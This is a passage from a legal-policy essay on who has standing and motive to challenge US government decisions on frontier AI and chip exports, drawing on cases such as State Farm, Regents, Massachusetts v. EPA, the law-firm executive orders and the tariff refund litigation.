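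The leading case on repealing a final rule is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically, starting with 1982 models. Under President Reagan the department cancelled the requirement. It reasoned that nearly all carmakers would choose automatic belts that passengers could detach, so the rule might save few lives at a cost of about $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule by the same standard as adopting one, which means examining the evidence and explaining its choice. All nine justices faulted the department for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

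The ruling did not require the department to keep the old rule, and in 1984 it issued a different one. In a 2009 case about broadcasting, the Court added that an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one, but must explain the change more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. So a new administration can usually repeal a safety rule if it justifies the change properly, but this takes time and creates a record that opponents can attack.

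*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) gave similar protection to a policy that had never gone through public comment. A 2012 memorandum had let immigrants who came to the country as children apply for protection from deportation and permission to work. The first Trump administration ended the programme with another memorandum in 2017 and argued that courts could not review the decision because, as in *Chaney*, it concerned enforcement. The justices disagreed, because the programme also gave people benefits, and set the withdrawal aside by five votes to four. The department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the benefits, or how some 700,000 people had arranged their lives around the policy. The majority refused to consider better reasons that a later Secretary supplied nine months after the withdrawal.

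*Regents* could help a testing laboratory that had hired staff because a federal policy required tests. It would help the public less, because they would have relied on the policy only in the sense of feeling safer.

Anyone who challenged the repeal of a frontier-testing rule would also need an injury, and most people would struggle to show one because the risk is remote and shared. An insurer might be a better plaintiff, since the challengers in *State Farm* were insurers, who pay when people are hurt in crashes. A company that insures businesses against cyberattacks would have claims data and could argue that weaker testing will raise its payouts. The government would answer that the Supreme Court refused to link doctors' extra costs to a looser drug rule, and that the justices in *State Farm* never discussed standing. The insurer would probably do better than the doctors because it could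 put evidence of its costs in the record, but it would need to show that the attacks came from models the rule would have caught.

The question is hypothetical for now because no federal regulation requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and leaves it to Congress to decide whether to require testing. The closest thing to a binding rule was the AI diffusion rule's control on exporting model weights, but *State Farm* did not protect it because BIS issued it under ECRA.

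| Form of safeguard | AI example | What officials must do to drop it | Best opening for a challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Executive Order 14110 | Sign another order | Officials break a statute or the Constitution in carrying out the new order |
| Guidance to agencies | OMB's 2024 memoranda | Issue new guidance | The old guidance gave people benefits, or a statute requires it |
| Proposed rule | BIS's reporting proposal | Nothing | A formal withdrawal with poor reasons |
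| Final rule | None on frontier safety | Usually invite comment, then give adequate reasons | Poor reasons or skipped steps, if the APA applies |

### When an agency does nothing

The APA lets any interested person petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a regulation, and the agency must respond within a reasonable time and briefly explain a refusal. Courts can review the refusal, as the Supreme Court did in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but they defer heavily to the agency, and a petitioner who sues must still show an injury.

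If the agency never answers, the petitioner can ask a judge to compel action that it has "unreasonably delayed". Judges consider the length of the delay, whether Congress set a deadline, whether lives are at stake and what other work the agency would have to put aside. In 1993 Public Citizen and a union petitioned for a stricter limit on workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration agreed that its limit was too high but kept postponing a new one. A federal appeals court ordered the agency to act in 2002, and the new limit came out in 2006, thirteen years after the petition. That was a strong case, with exposed workers as plaintiffs and an agency whose job was to regulate the hazard, and AI has no equivalent agency.

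In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court restricted suits over agency inaction. Congress had told the Interior Department to manage certain land in a way that kept it suitable as wilderness, and campaigners sued because they said the department was letting off-road vehicles damage it. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that a judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. The department had to preserve the land, but it could choose how, and the justices did not want judges supervising its daily management.

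A suit against the government for failing to make frontier AI safe would fail under this test. Even a statute ordering the Commerce Department to "ensure the safety of frontier models" would be too general to enforce. A court could enforce a statute ordering the department to publish a testing standard by a particular date, but only if the plaintiff had standing.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

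A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns about innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order disclaims any authority for a mandatory licence and includes the usual clause denying private rights. A developer therefore could not sue simply because a review overran 30 days, nor could a member of the public sue simply because no review took place.

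The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The tests covered risks involving cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public disclosure of the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

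Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework by early August but showed it only to participating companies. The framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Anyone arguing that officials had departed from their own procedure would have no public copy to quote.

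### Restrictions on releases

The most severe restriction of 2026 was the Commerce Department's order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came ten days after the executive order and did not rely on it. Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June required a licence for access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The shutdown that followed lasted nineteen days and affected all users because Anthropic could not check their nationality in real time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls after a security review with the company.

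BIS had often sent such letters to chip companies, but never one so broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter or needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Its legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners from all countries. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a more basic objection. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

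The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this to working backwards from compiled software to its source code, which engineers can do, although the rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good, but distillation may be considerably easier at scale. The government would also need only to avoid a clear violation to defeat an ultra vires claim.

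Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies on 26 June and made it generally available on 9 July. It said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now decide which standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Companies agree, according to the think tank, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank criticizes the administration but accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that no statute or published rule governs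 the process.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, denied in June that the order would lead to an "FDA for AI" and pointed out that its text "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. He was right about the text, but he was writing before the letter to Anthropic, which required an actual licence under a different law. "Licensing" fits the GPT-5.6 case less well because OpenAI was legally free to refuse, though nobody outside the government knows what officials would have done if it had.

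### Who could contest a request

According to another article on Just Security, courts would immediately block a permit system that had no basis in statute. They probably would if officials put the system in writing and somebody sued. A request to one company is much harder to challenge in court, because it probably is not final agency action if it carries no stated consequence.

The First Amendment offers a way round this problem because it forbids officials to suppress speech through threats as well as orders. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, of pressing companies to drop it as a customer. She had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. Officials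 may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it into punishing someone's speech. The Court looked at the official's wording, her power over the company, any mention of consequences and whether the company took her words as a threat.

OpenAI could have argued that it had good reason to feel threatened, because the government had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier. But the two offices that made the request did not control export licences, and there is no public evidence of an explicit threat. It is also doubtful that the request targeted speech. Vullo allegedly acted because of the NRA's views, whereas officials cited security as their reason for limiting GPT-5.6. *Vullo* does not apply unless courts treat the release of a model as speech, which is unsettled. Even a developer that met the test might get only an injunction. The NRA lost its damages claim against Vullo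 in 2025, when an appeals court held that she was immune because the law had not been clear in 2018.

Customers and users face a different obstacle, which the Supreme Court set out in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over pressure from Biden administration officials on platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing to seek an injunction. Because platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had been doing so before the officials became involved, the plaintiffs could not tie particular removals to particular officials. They also could not show that officials were likely to cause more removals soon, because officials' contacts with the platforms had become much rarer by then.

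In March 2026 the administration proposed a law that would give Americans redress if agencies censor what AI platforms produce. *Constitutional Collision* (2026), by the intellectual-property law firm MBHB, warns that *Murthy* would be an obstacle to such claims, because a user would have to link official pressure to a specific output. Users would seldom know why a model had declined to answer.

A business that could not get GPT-5.6 in June would have had less trouble showing causation, since OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request. But the restriction ended after thirteen days, and to get an injunction against a future one, the business would need evidence that it was likely to be affected again. Courts do hear challenges to short-lived acts that have already ended if they are likely to recur, but a single episode is weak evidence of that.

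Legion, the legal-software start-up, sued over the formal letter to Anthropic, so it did not need to prove that a request was really an order. It also claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government could argue that the case ended when Lutnick withdrew the controls, about a week after Legion filed. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), however, the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after officials took him off the No Fly List, because they had not shown that he would stay off it. Lutnick based the withdrawal on the risks "now presented" by the models, which leaves him room to reimpose the controls.

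The most promising plaintiff under the voluntary framework is probably a company that officials leave off the list of trusted partners. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have early access and that nobody has published the criteria. A small security firm whose rivals get a powerful new model weeks before it does would have ordinary competitor standing. The government helps choose the partners, but the firm would still have to show that officials, not the developer, had excluded it. The Center for American Progress imagines a more alarming case, in which the Republican National Committee gets early access before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. The Democrats would have a strong First Amendment claim if they found out in time.

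People who think the voluntary tests are too weak have no comparable claim. A developer that releases a model without offering it for review breaks no federal rule, and the officials who let it do so have not skipped any step that Congress required.

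## Why firms that could sue often do not

OpenAI said it did not want the process that delayed GPT-5.6 to become the norm, yet it limited the release as officials had asked and did not go to court. A firm in that position has to weigh what it would gain by winning against the drawbacks of suing, of which lawyers' fees are often the smallest.

Some firms do not sue because the decision they could challenge benefits them overall. Nvidia had to pay a duty on its H200s for China, but it could not have sold them there without the export licences.

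A firm may also depend on the officials it would be suing, which can matter even after a court has settled the law. By June 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled President Trump's emergency tariffs unlawful, and many importers needed only to file a claim to get their money back. Jonathan Todd, a logistics lawyer, said in *Tariff Refunds Are Flowing, but Uncertainty Remains for Importers* (2026), published by ISM, a purchasing managers' association, that some still hesitated because they had heard talk from the administration that it might look more favourably on companies that did not claim refunds. Others feared that their customers would demand a share of the money.

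A firm may also decline to sue because it would pay for a challenge that could help its whole industry. Suppose an unlawful charge costs each of ten firms $10 million, and a lawsuit has a 40 percent chance of ending it for all of them. The expected benefit is $40 million across the ten firms but only $4 million for the firm that sues. If that firm spends $3 million on lawyers and faces a 10 percent chance that officials retaliate by cancelling a $50 million contract, its expected cost is $8 million. Each firm does better by waiting for another to sue, so possibly none will.

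Finally, a firm can settle privately. This is better for the firm than suing if it has to give up little, or if winning in court would not repair its relations with the government.

### The law firms that sued and those that settled

In early 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. He told agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and make government contractors disclose whether they used the firms. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in the district court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). Nine other firms made deals and pledged a total of about $940 million in free legal work, according to Wehle's *Big Law's Billion-Dollar Capitulation*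 (2026).

Firms were less timid than nine settlements and four lawsuits make them look. Only five firms received a full executive order, and four of those sued. The other eight settled to avoid an order Trump had not yet signed. They had weaker grounds to sue because they had only been threatened, and modest concessions could end the threat.

Paul Weiss was the one firm that received an executive order and settled. In the WilmerHale case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted that the Paul Weiss order substantially mirrored the one against Perkins Coie, so the two firms had nearly the same injury and the same legal claims. A judge had blocked much of the Perkins Coie order two days before Trump signed the one against Paul Weiss, so Paul Weiss had good reason to expect that it would win if it sued.

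Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, explained why the firm made a deal with the administration instead of suing in an email to his staff, which Lat (2025) published in *Brad Karp's Email To Paul Weiss About Its Deal*. The firm's lawyers had prepared a lawsuit, but clients had said they could not stay with a firm that the administration regarded as an enemy, and Karp thought an injunction would not change their minds. He had hoped other firms would offer public support, but learned that some were trying to recruit his clients and lawyers. Paul Weiss agreed to provide $10 million of free work a year for four years.

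Karp was defending an unpopular decision, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger. The four firms that sued are still in business, and at least one large client, Microsoft, preferred a firm that fought. That spring it replaced Simpson Thacher, which had settled, with Jenner & Block in a Delaware lawsuit. But Karp could not have known this in March, and his general point is sound, because clients may still believe the government is hostile to their lawyers after a judge cancels an order.

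The deals also proved cheap. Kirkland & Ellis pledged $125 million in free legal work, about 1.4 percent of its 2024 revenue, which Public Notice's *The lawyers who caved* puts at nearly $9 billion. According to ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026), the firm had provided at least $11.8 million of work by November 2026, less than a tenth of the pledge, and had turned down some requests, including one to work on renaming the Kennedy Center. However, congressional Democrats are investigating the agreements, and Masnick (2026) argues in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* that the deals have started new disputes with the administration.

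The four law firms that sued have spent more than eighteen months in litigation, while one of their competitors ended its dispute in six days. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The judges heard argument in May, and the appeals were still pending in early November, according to Michaels (2026), in *Will the Big Cowering Law Firms Now Stand Up to Trump*.

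Lat thought the Paul Weiss deal would encourage Trump to issue more meritless orders. Trump signed three more within three weeks, though he might have done so anyway. The settlements also affected people who were not party to them. Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Norm Eisen, a lawyer who organises challenges to the administration, used to call Karp for free help. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms now handle an outsize share of these challenges because they fear retribution less.

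Law firms' free work for the government could make it harder to challenge decisions on AI. Kirkland's free work included about $4 million worth for the Commerce Department, which contains BIS. A firm that advises the department may have a conflict of interest if a client wants to sue it over a chip licence. Nvidia can hire any lawyer, but a start-up or non-profit that needs free counsel has fewer large firms to ask.

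### Who sued over the emergency tariffs

V.O.S. Selections, a New York wine importer, and four other small businesses sued over the tariffs in April 2025. The Liberty Justice Center, a non-profit law firm, represented them for free. Learning Resources, a family-owned maker of educational toys in Illinois, sued the same month, represented by Akin, a large commercial law firm. Most big retailers and manufacturers, which were paying far more in tariffs, left the litigation to them.

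Costco filed its own suit on 28 November 2025, three weeks after the Supreme Court heard argument on the tariffs and several justices sounded sceptical of them. By then Costco was taking little risk, and it sued mainly to protect its claim to a refund.

The justices ruled six to three against the tariffs on 20 February 2026. In March the Court of International Trade ordered refunds for everyone who had paid. About 330,000 importers were owed an estimated $166 billion, according to Katten's *The $166 Billion Question*. That is roughly $500,000 each on average. The order covered more than 53 million shipments (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026, *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court's IEEPA Ruling*). By June the government had paid back at least $20 billion, much of it presumably to companies that had never sued.

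Waiting still carried some risk. The government is appealing the part of the order that covers older shipments, whose duties Customs had finalised more than 80 days earlier. It argues that only companies that sued can recover duties on these shipments. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … Securing Refunds for Finally Liquidated Entries* advises companies that have not sued to do so as an "insurance policy". Filing requires a summons, a complaint and some disclosures about the company. On 6 October Customs began accepting refund claims on such shipments, but only from plaintiffs, according to *CBP Opens CAPE Phase 3 Refund Filing Channel* (2026).

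The small importers who sued first are still litigating for those who did not. In October the V.O.S. group told the trade court that the court could grant relief to companies outside the lawsuit. In November lawyers in a class action asked for automatic refunds for all eligible importers (Rogelberg 2026, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*).

The emergency tariffs had some 330,000 possible plaintiffs, so the cases against them do not show that somebody will always sue over a serious illegality. If only one importer in 10,000 had been willing to go first, about 33 would have come forward. Nvidia and AMD are nearly the only companies that pay the chip charge. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of suing, the chance that at least one would sue would be 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. A non-profit that wanted to challenge the emergency tariffs could look for a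 willing client among thousands of small businesses, but to challenge the chip charge on behalf of those who pay it, it would have to persuade Nvidia or AMD.

### Why Anthropic sued and Nvidia did not

Nvidia and AMD might have lost their licences to sell chips to China if they had won a court case over the chip payments, and Nvidia also needs BIS's approval to sell in many other countries. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, saw a "very good chance" that courts would strike the arrangement down, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. That gave outsiders a reason to sue but did little to change the two companies' incentives.

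Peter Harrell expected no lawsuit from Nvidia or AMD, but predicted in the same article that "other exporters will eventually sue" if export fees became institutionalised. The January 2026 duty formalised the chip charge, but only for a narrow class of chips, so few other exporters had to pay it. If officials began charging many companies for licences, a lawsuit would quickly become more likely, because some would have little business with the government and others could not afford the fee.

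Anthropic had much more to gain from suing. Officials had already carried out their threat, so silence would not have protected it from the designation. Settling would have meant giving up restrictions that Dario Amodei had publicly refused to drop. Anthropic also expected the designation to cost it billions of dollars in revenue, far more than its military contract was worth, so even an expensive lawsuit was cheap by comparison. And its free-speech claim was strong enough to win in California.

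The department probably could have avoided most of this litigation by letting the contract lapse. Anthropic would have lost some revenue, but its legal claim would have been weak, and it would have had a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future customer. Pete Hegseth's order to contractors instead caused Anthropic a large loss and gave it a good case.

Anthropic has fought other restrictions, but it does not appear to have sued over the Commerce Department's June order, even though the order led it to shut off its two newest models. ECRA would have made a challenge harder, and the company could negotiate with officials who wanted a security review rather than a change in its principles. Its customer Legion, which had no part in those talks, went to court.

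### Rivals and customers of the chipmakers

Dong's list of businesses that the chip licences hurt is long, but few of them have a good reason to sue.

Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have an easier remedy than suing, because Beijing can refuse the imports. A Chinese company that asked an American judge to enforce American export controls would also contradict its own government, which has long called those controls illegitimate. Intel might want Nvidia to have fewer customers, but it would like to sell to China itself, and the US government has owned about a tenth of the company since August 2025.

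Cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and may need BIS licences for their data centres abroad. If they sued to block Nvidia's sales to China, they would risk annoying both their main supplier and their regulator over the loss of some Chinese customers. American buyers whose orders might be late also depend on Nvidia, and its Chinese sales were probably too small to delay those orders much. They would do better to negotiate with Nvidia for earlier delivery.

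Anthropic is the most plausible exception. Amodei has publicly compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Chinese developers compete with his company. Anthropic was also already suing the government, so it had less goodwill to lose. But Anthropic needs Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. A lawsuit would have set Anthropic against Nvidia, its claim would have been uncertain, and its commercial loss would have been hard to measure.

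A trade association could spread the costs of a lawsuit and hide which member wanted it. This works best when the members agree, as TechNet's did in supporting Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum's members are less likely to agree on chip exports, because they include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have large interests on both sides.

### Which decisions have a plaintiff

The table lists the people whom each kind of decision affects. A lawsuit that a court can decide needs somebody in the last column.

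| Decision | Who gains | Who loses | Who has standing | Who has a motive | Who has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS refuses a chip licence | Chinese chipmakers | The exporter and its customer | The exporter | The exporter, unless it fears for its other licences | The exporter, sometimes, though with few legal claims |
| BIS grants a licence and the government takes a share | Nvidia, AMD, Chinese buyers | Rival chipmakers, some AI developers, people whom the chips may endanger | Nvidia, AMD, probably Chinese buyers, and rivals while sales continue | Security and safety groups | **Nobody so far** |
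| The government excludes an AI supplier | Rival developers | The supplier and contractors that use its product | The supplier and those contractors | The supplier and some contractors | The supplier, and contractors whom FASCSA probably shuts out |
| The military buys AI on permissive terms | The winning developer | Losing bidders, people whom officials might monitor | Losing bidders | Losing bidders, civil-liberties groups | Losing bidders, but about the contract and not the monitoring |
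| Officials withdraw a safeguard or leave it voluntary | Developers | People at risk | Nobody clearly | Safety groups | **Nobody** |
| Commerce restricts a model by formal order | Rival developers | The developer and its customers | The developer and its customers | Customers such as Legion | Customers such as Legion |
| Officials ask a developer to limit a release | The trusted partners | The developer and firms left off the list | Perhaps firms left off the list | Firms left off the list | Perhaps firms left off the list |

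Every decision that restricts someone has a possible plaintiff. The two decisions with no plaintiff listed both relax a control. Several companies could probably have challenged the chip licences but chose not to, while the groups that object to weak safeguards would sue if a court would hear them. When the government buys on permissive terms, a losing bidder can sue, but it wants the contract and may well have offered the same terms, so it may have little reason to object to them.

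### Whether silence means that little harm was done

Firms may stay out of court because they have not lost much. This plausibly explains why many rivals and customers in the chip dispute did not sue, since Nvidia's licensed sales to China were modest and soon stopped. If a competitor had been losing billions, as Anthropic expected to, it would have been much more likely to sue.

But other firms stayed quiet even though they were badly hurt. Most of the 330,000 importers had not sued when the Supreme Court heard the tariff case, although the government was holding billions of dollars that it had unlawfully collected from them. Karp wrote that the order could easily have destroyed his firm, and he shelved the lawsuit anyway. These firms did not sue because somebody else was suing or because suing might have made things worse.

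A fairer test is what firms do once objecting becomes safe. Importers claimed refunds in large numbers when Customs opened a website for them in April 2026, which is strong evidence that their earlier silence was not indifference. Nobody has tested this with the chip charge. If a court ordered refunds of the duty without anyone having to ask, Nvidia would probably accept them.

Even that test would measure only companies' losses. If Chinese developers use H200s to build a dangerous model, most of the harm will fall on people who had no licence, contract or refund at stake. They could not have sued beforehand, so the absence of lawsuits from them is not evidence about the size of the risk.

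## States, legislators and rights to sue created by statute

A state government is in some ways a better plaintiff than its residents. It owns hospitals, universities and computer systems that an AI-assisted attack could damage, its attorney general probably sues federal agencies often, and it has little need of BIS's goodwill. Members of Congress who object to a decision also have a motive to sue, and Congress can give other people a right to sue by statute. The Supreme Court has limited standing for all of these plaintiffs.

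### What a state has to show

A state cannot sue the federal government merely to protect its residents and has to show an injury of its own. In *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court reasoned that the federal government represents those residents too. The Court applied the rule again in 2023, when Texas objected on behalf of its residents to federal rules on adopting Native American children.

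Massachusetts established standing in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) because it owned coastal land that the rising sea was already covering. The EPA had refused a petition to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a 5–4 majority, said the state deserved "special solicitude" on standing because Congress had provided a right to contest such a refusal and because states give up their usual means of protecting themselves when they join the Union. Massachusetts cannot invade Rhode Island to force it to cut emissions, it cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with India, and federal law may override its own rules on cars. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented because he found no basis for the special treatment and thought the link between new American cars and the lost coastline was too speculative.

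The point in Massachusetts v. EPA about the powers states surrendered applies well to frontier AI, since no state can control chip exports and the administration wants to override state AI laws. The rest of the case fits badly. A state could petition an agency to regulate frontier models, but Congress has not required any agency to do so, whereas the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate dangerous pollution from cars. Massachusetts could also point to land it had already lost.

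In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), six states challenged President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The justices held, 6–3, that Missouri had standing because the plan would cost MOHELA, a student-loan company the state had created, about $44 million a year in fees. MOHELA could have sued but did not. Justice Elena Kagan noted in dissent that Missouri had needed a public-records request to get documents from the company.

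The ruling may help with AI because it lets a state sue over an injury to a body it controls, even if that body would rather not sue. Suppose a state university's order for Nvidia chips arrives late because of licensed sales to China. The university may not want to antagonise Nvidia or the federal agencies that fund its research, but the state's attorney general could sue over the university's loss. She would still have to prove that the licence caused the delay and overcome ECRA's limits on judicial review.

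*United States v. Texas*, decided a week before the student-debt case, restricts state standing much more than that case does. Texas and Louisiana challenged guidelines that told immigration officers whom to arrest first, arguing that fewer arrests meant higher state spending on prisons and social services. The Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, relied on the principle that nobody has standing to demand that the government prosecute somebody else. He added in a footnote that federal policies often affect state revenue or spending indirectly, and that a state's claim to standing can be weaker when it rests only on such effects.

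That footnote is the main reason to doubt that a state could sue over the tax it loses on Nvidia's profits. It also weakens the argument that a state can sue because lax federal AI rules will raise its policing or health care costs. But Kavanaugh wrote that states might still be able to sue if an agency abandoned enforcement altogether, if the policy also provided legal benefits, or if Congress had authorised the suit. He distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* because it challenged a refusal to make a rule rather than a decision about whom to arrest. A state would therefore do better to contest the repeal of an AI safety rule than a decision to stop enforcing it.

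### The 3D-printed gun files

States have already gone to court over a loosened export control on computer files. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had posted files for making plastic guns at home with a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take them offline, because foreigners could download them and the department treated that as an unlicensed export of arms. The company sued, and in 2018 the department settled and agreed to let it publish the files.

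Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on 31 July 2018 Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the change, a day before the company planned to publish. More states joined later. The states argued that plastic guns without serial numbers would get past metal detectors in their courthouses and prisons and make it harder to enforce their gun laws. Government lawyers replied that the department controlled exports and had no responsibility for crimes that Americans might commit at home. Lasnik found that the states had standing. In November 2019 he cancelled the decision because the department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice or explained why it no longer believed its own warnings about the files.

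In an AI version of this case, BIS might drop a control on the weights of a powerful model, and states might argue that criminals would use the model against their hospitals. As with the guns, the harm would depend on strangers who downloaded the files. Lasnik did not require the states in the gun case to identify a future criminal, but their causal chain was simpler, since a printed gun is plainly a weapon and it was obvious which of their buildings it would threaten.

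In January 2020 the administration tried again with a formal rule that moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. A group of 22 states and the District of Columbia won another injunction, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it by two votes to one in *Washington v. Department of State* (2021). The majority held that the Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing decisions to remove items from the munitions list as well as decisions to add them, and that ECRA barred the APA claim against the Commerce Department. The dissenting judge thought that a bar on reviewing a "designation" did not cover a removal.

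The states established standing, which most challengers cannot do, but lost because Congress had barred courts from reviewing their kind of claim. A state that contested a loosened control on model weights would probably meet the same result, unless it could show that BIS had broken a clear command or violated the Constitution. The litigation still had some effect, as the 2020 rule kept a licence requirement for ready-to-print gun files posted online, which was part of what the states wanted.

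### The order against state AI laws

States are in a stronger position to sue when the federal government acts against their own laws, because a threat to a state's power to make and enforce law is an injury to the state itself. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of minimal regulation, and the Commerce Secretary to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days.

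The order also directed that states with laws on the list lose access to part of the funds in a federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies were to consider attaching conditions to other grants, requiring a state with an offending law to promise not to enforce it while it received the money. As usual, the last section provides that the order gives no one an enforceable right.

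The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The first lawsuit to follow came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April over a law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law the December order names. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation.

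Nobody disputed standing in *xAI v. Weiser*, a challenge to Colorado's AI Act. xAI said the law would force it to change its models, so it was the object of the regulation. The federal government did not have to prove any injury, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an unconditional right to join an equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important. Colorado did not oppose the federal government's joining, and it agreed not to enforce the law until the judge had ruled on an injunction that xAI had yet to request, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case. No ruling had followed by mid-November. Meanwhile, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*. The administration seems to have missed the repeal, since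 a federal proposal of July 2026 still singled out the old law, according to Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department filed a statement in that case in August without taking a side on the injunction that xAI wanted, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The argument there was about timing and harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office told the judge that xAI had waited until the last minute to sue and could show only a small financial loss. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction because xAI had not proved immediate, irreparable harm, and he left the free-speech question open, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports. A third xAI suit, over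 a California law on disclosing training data, is on appeal in the Ninth Circuit after a judge refused an injunction there too, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

No state appears to have sued over the December order itself, partly because the order has had little effect on states so far. Baker Botts notes that a state law is at risk only after the Commerce Department refers it, the Justice Department sues and a court grants relief. By mid-June the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

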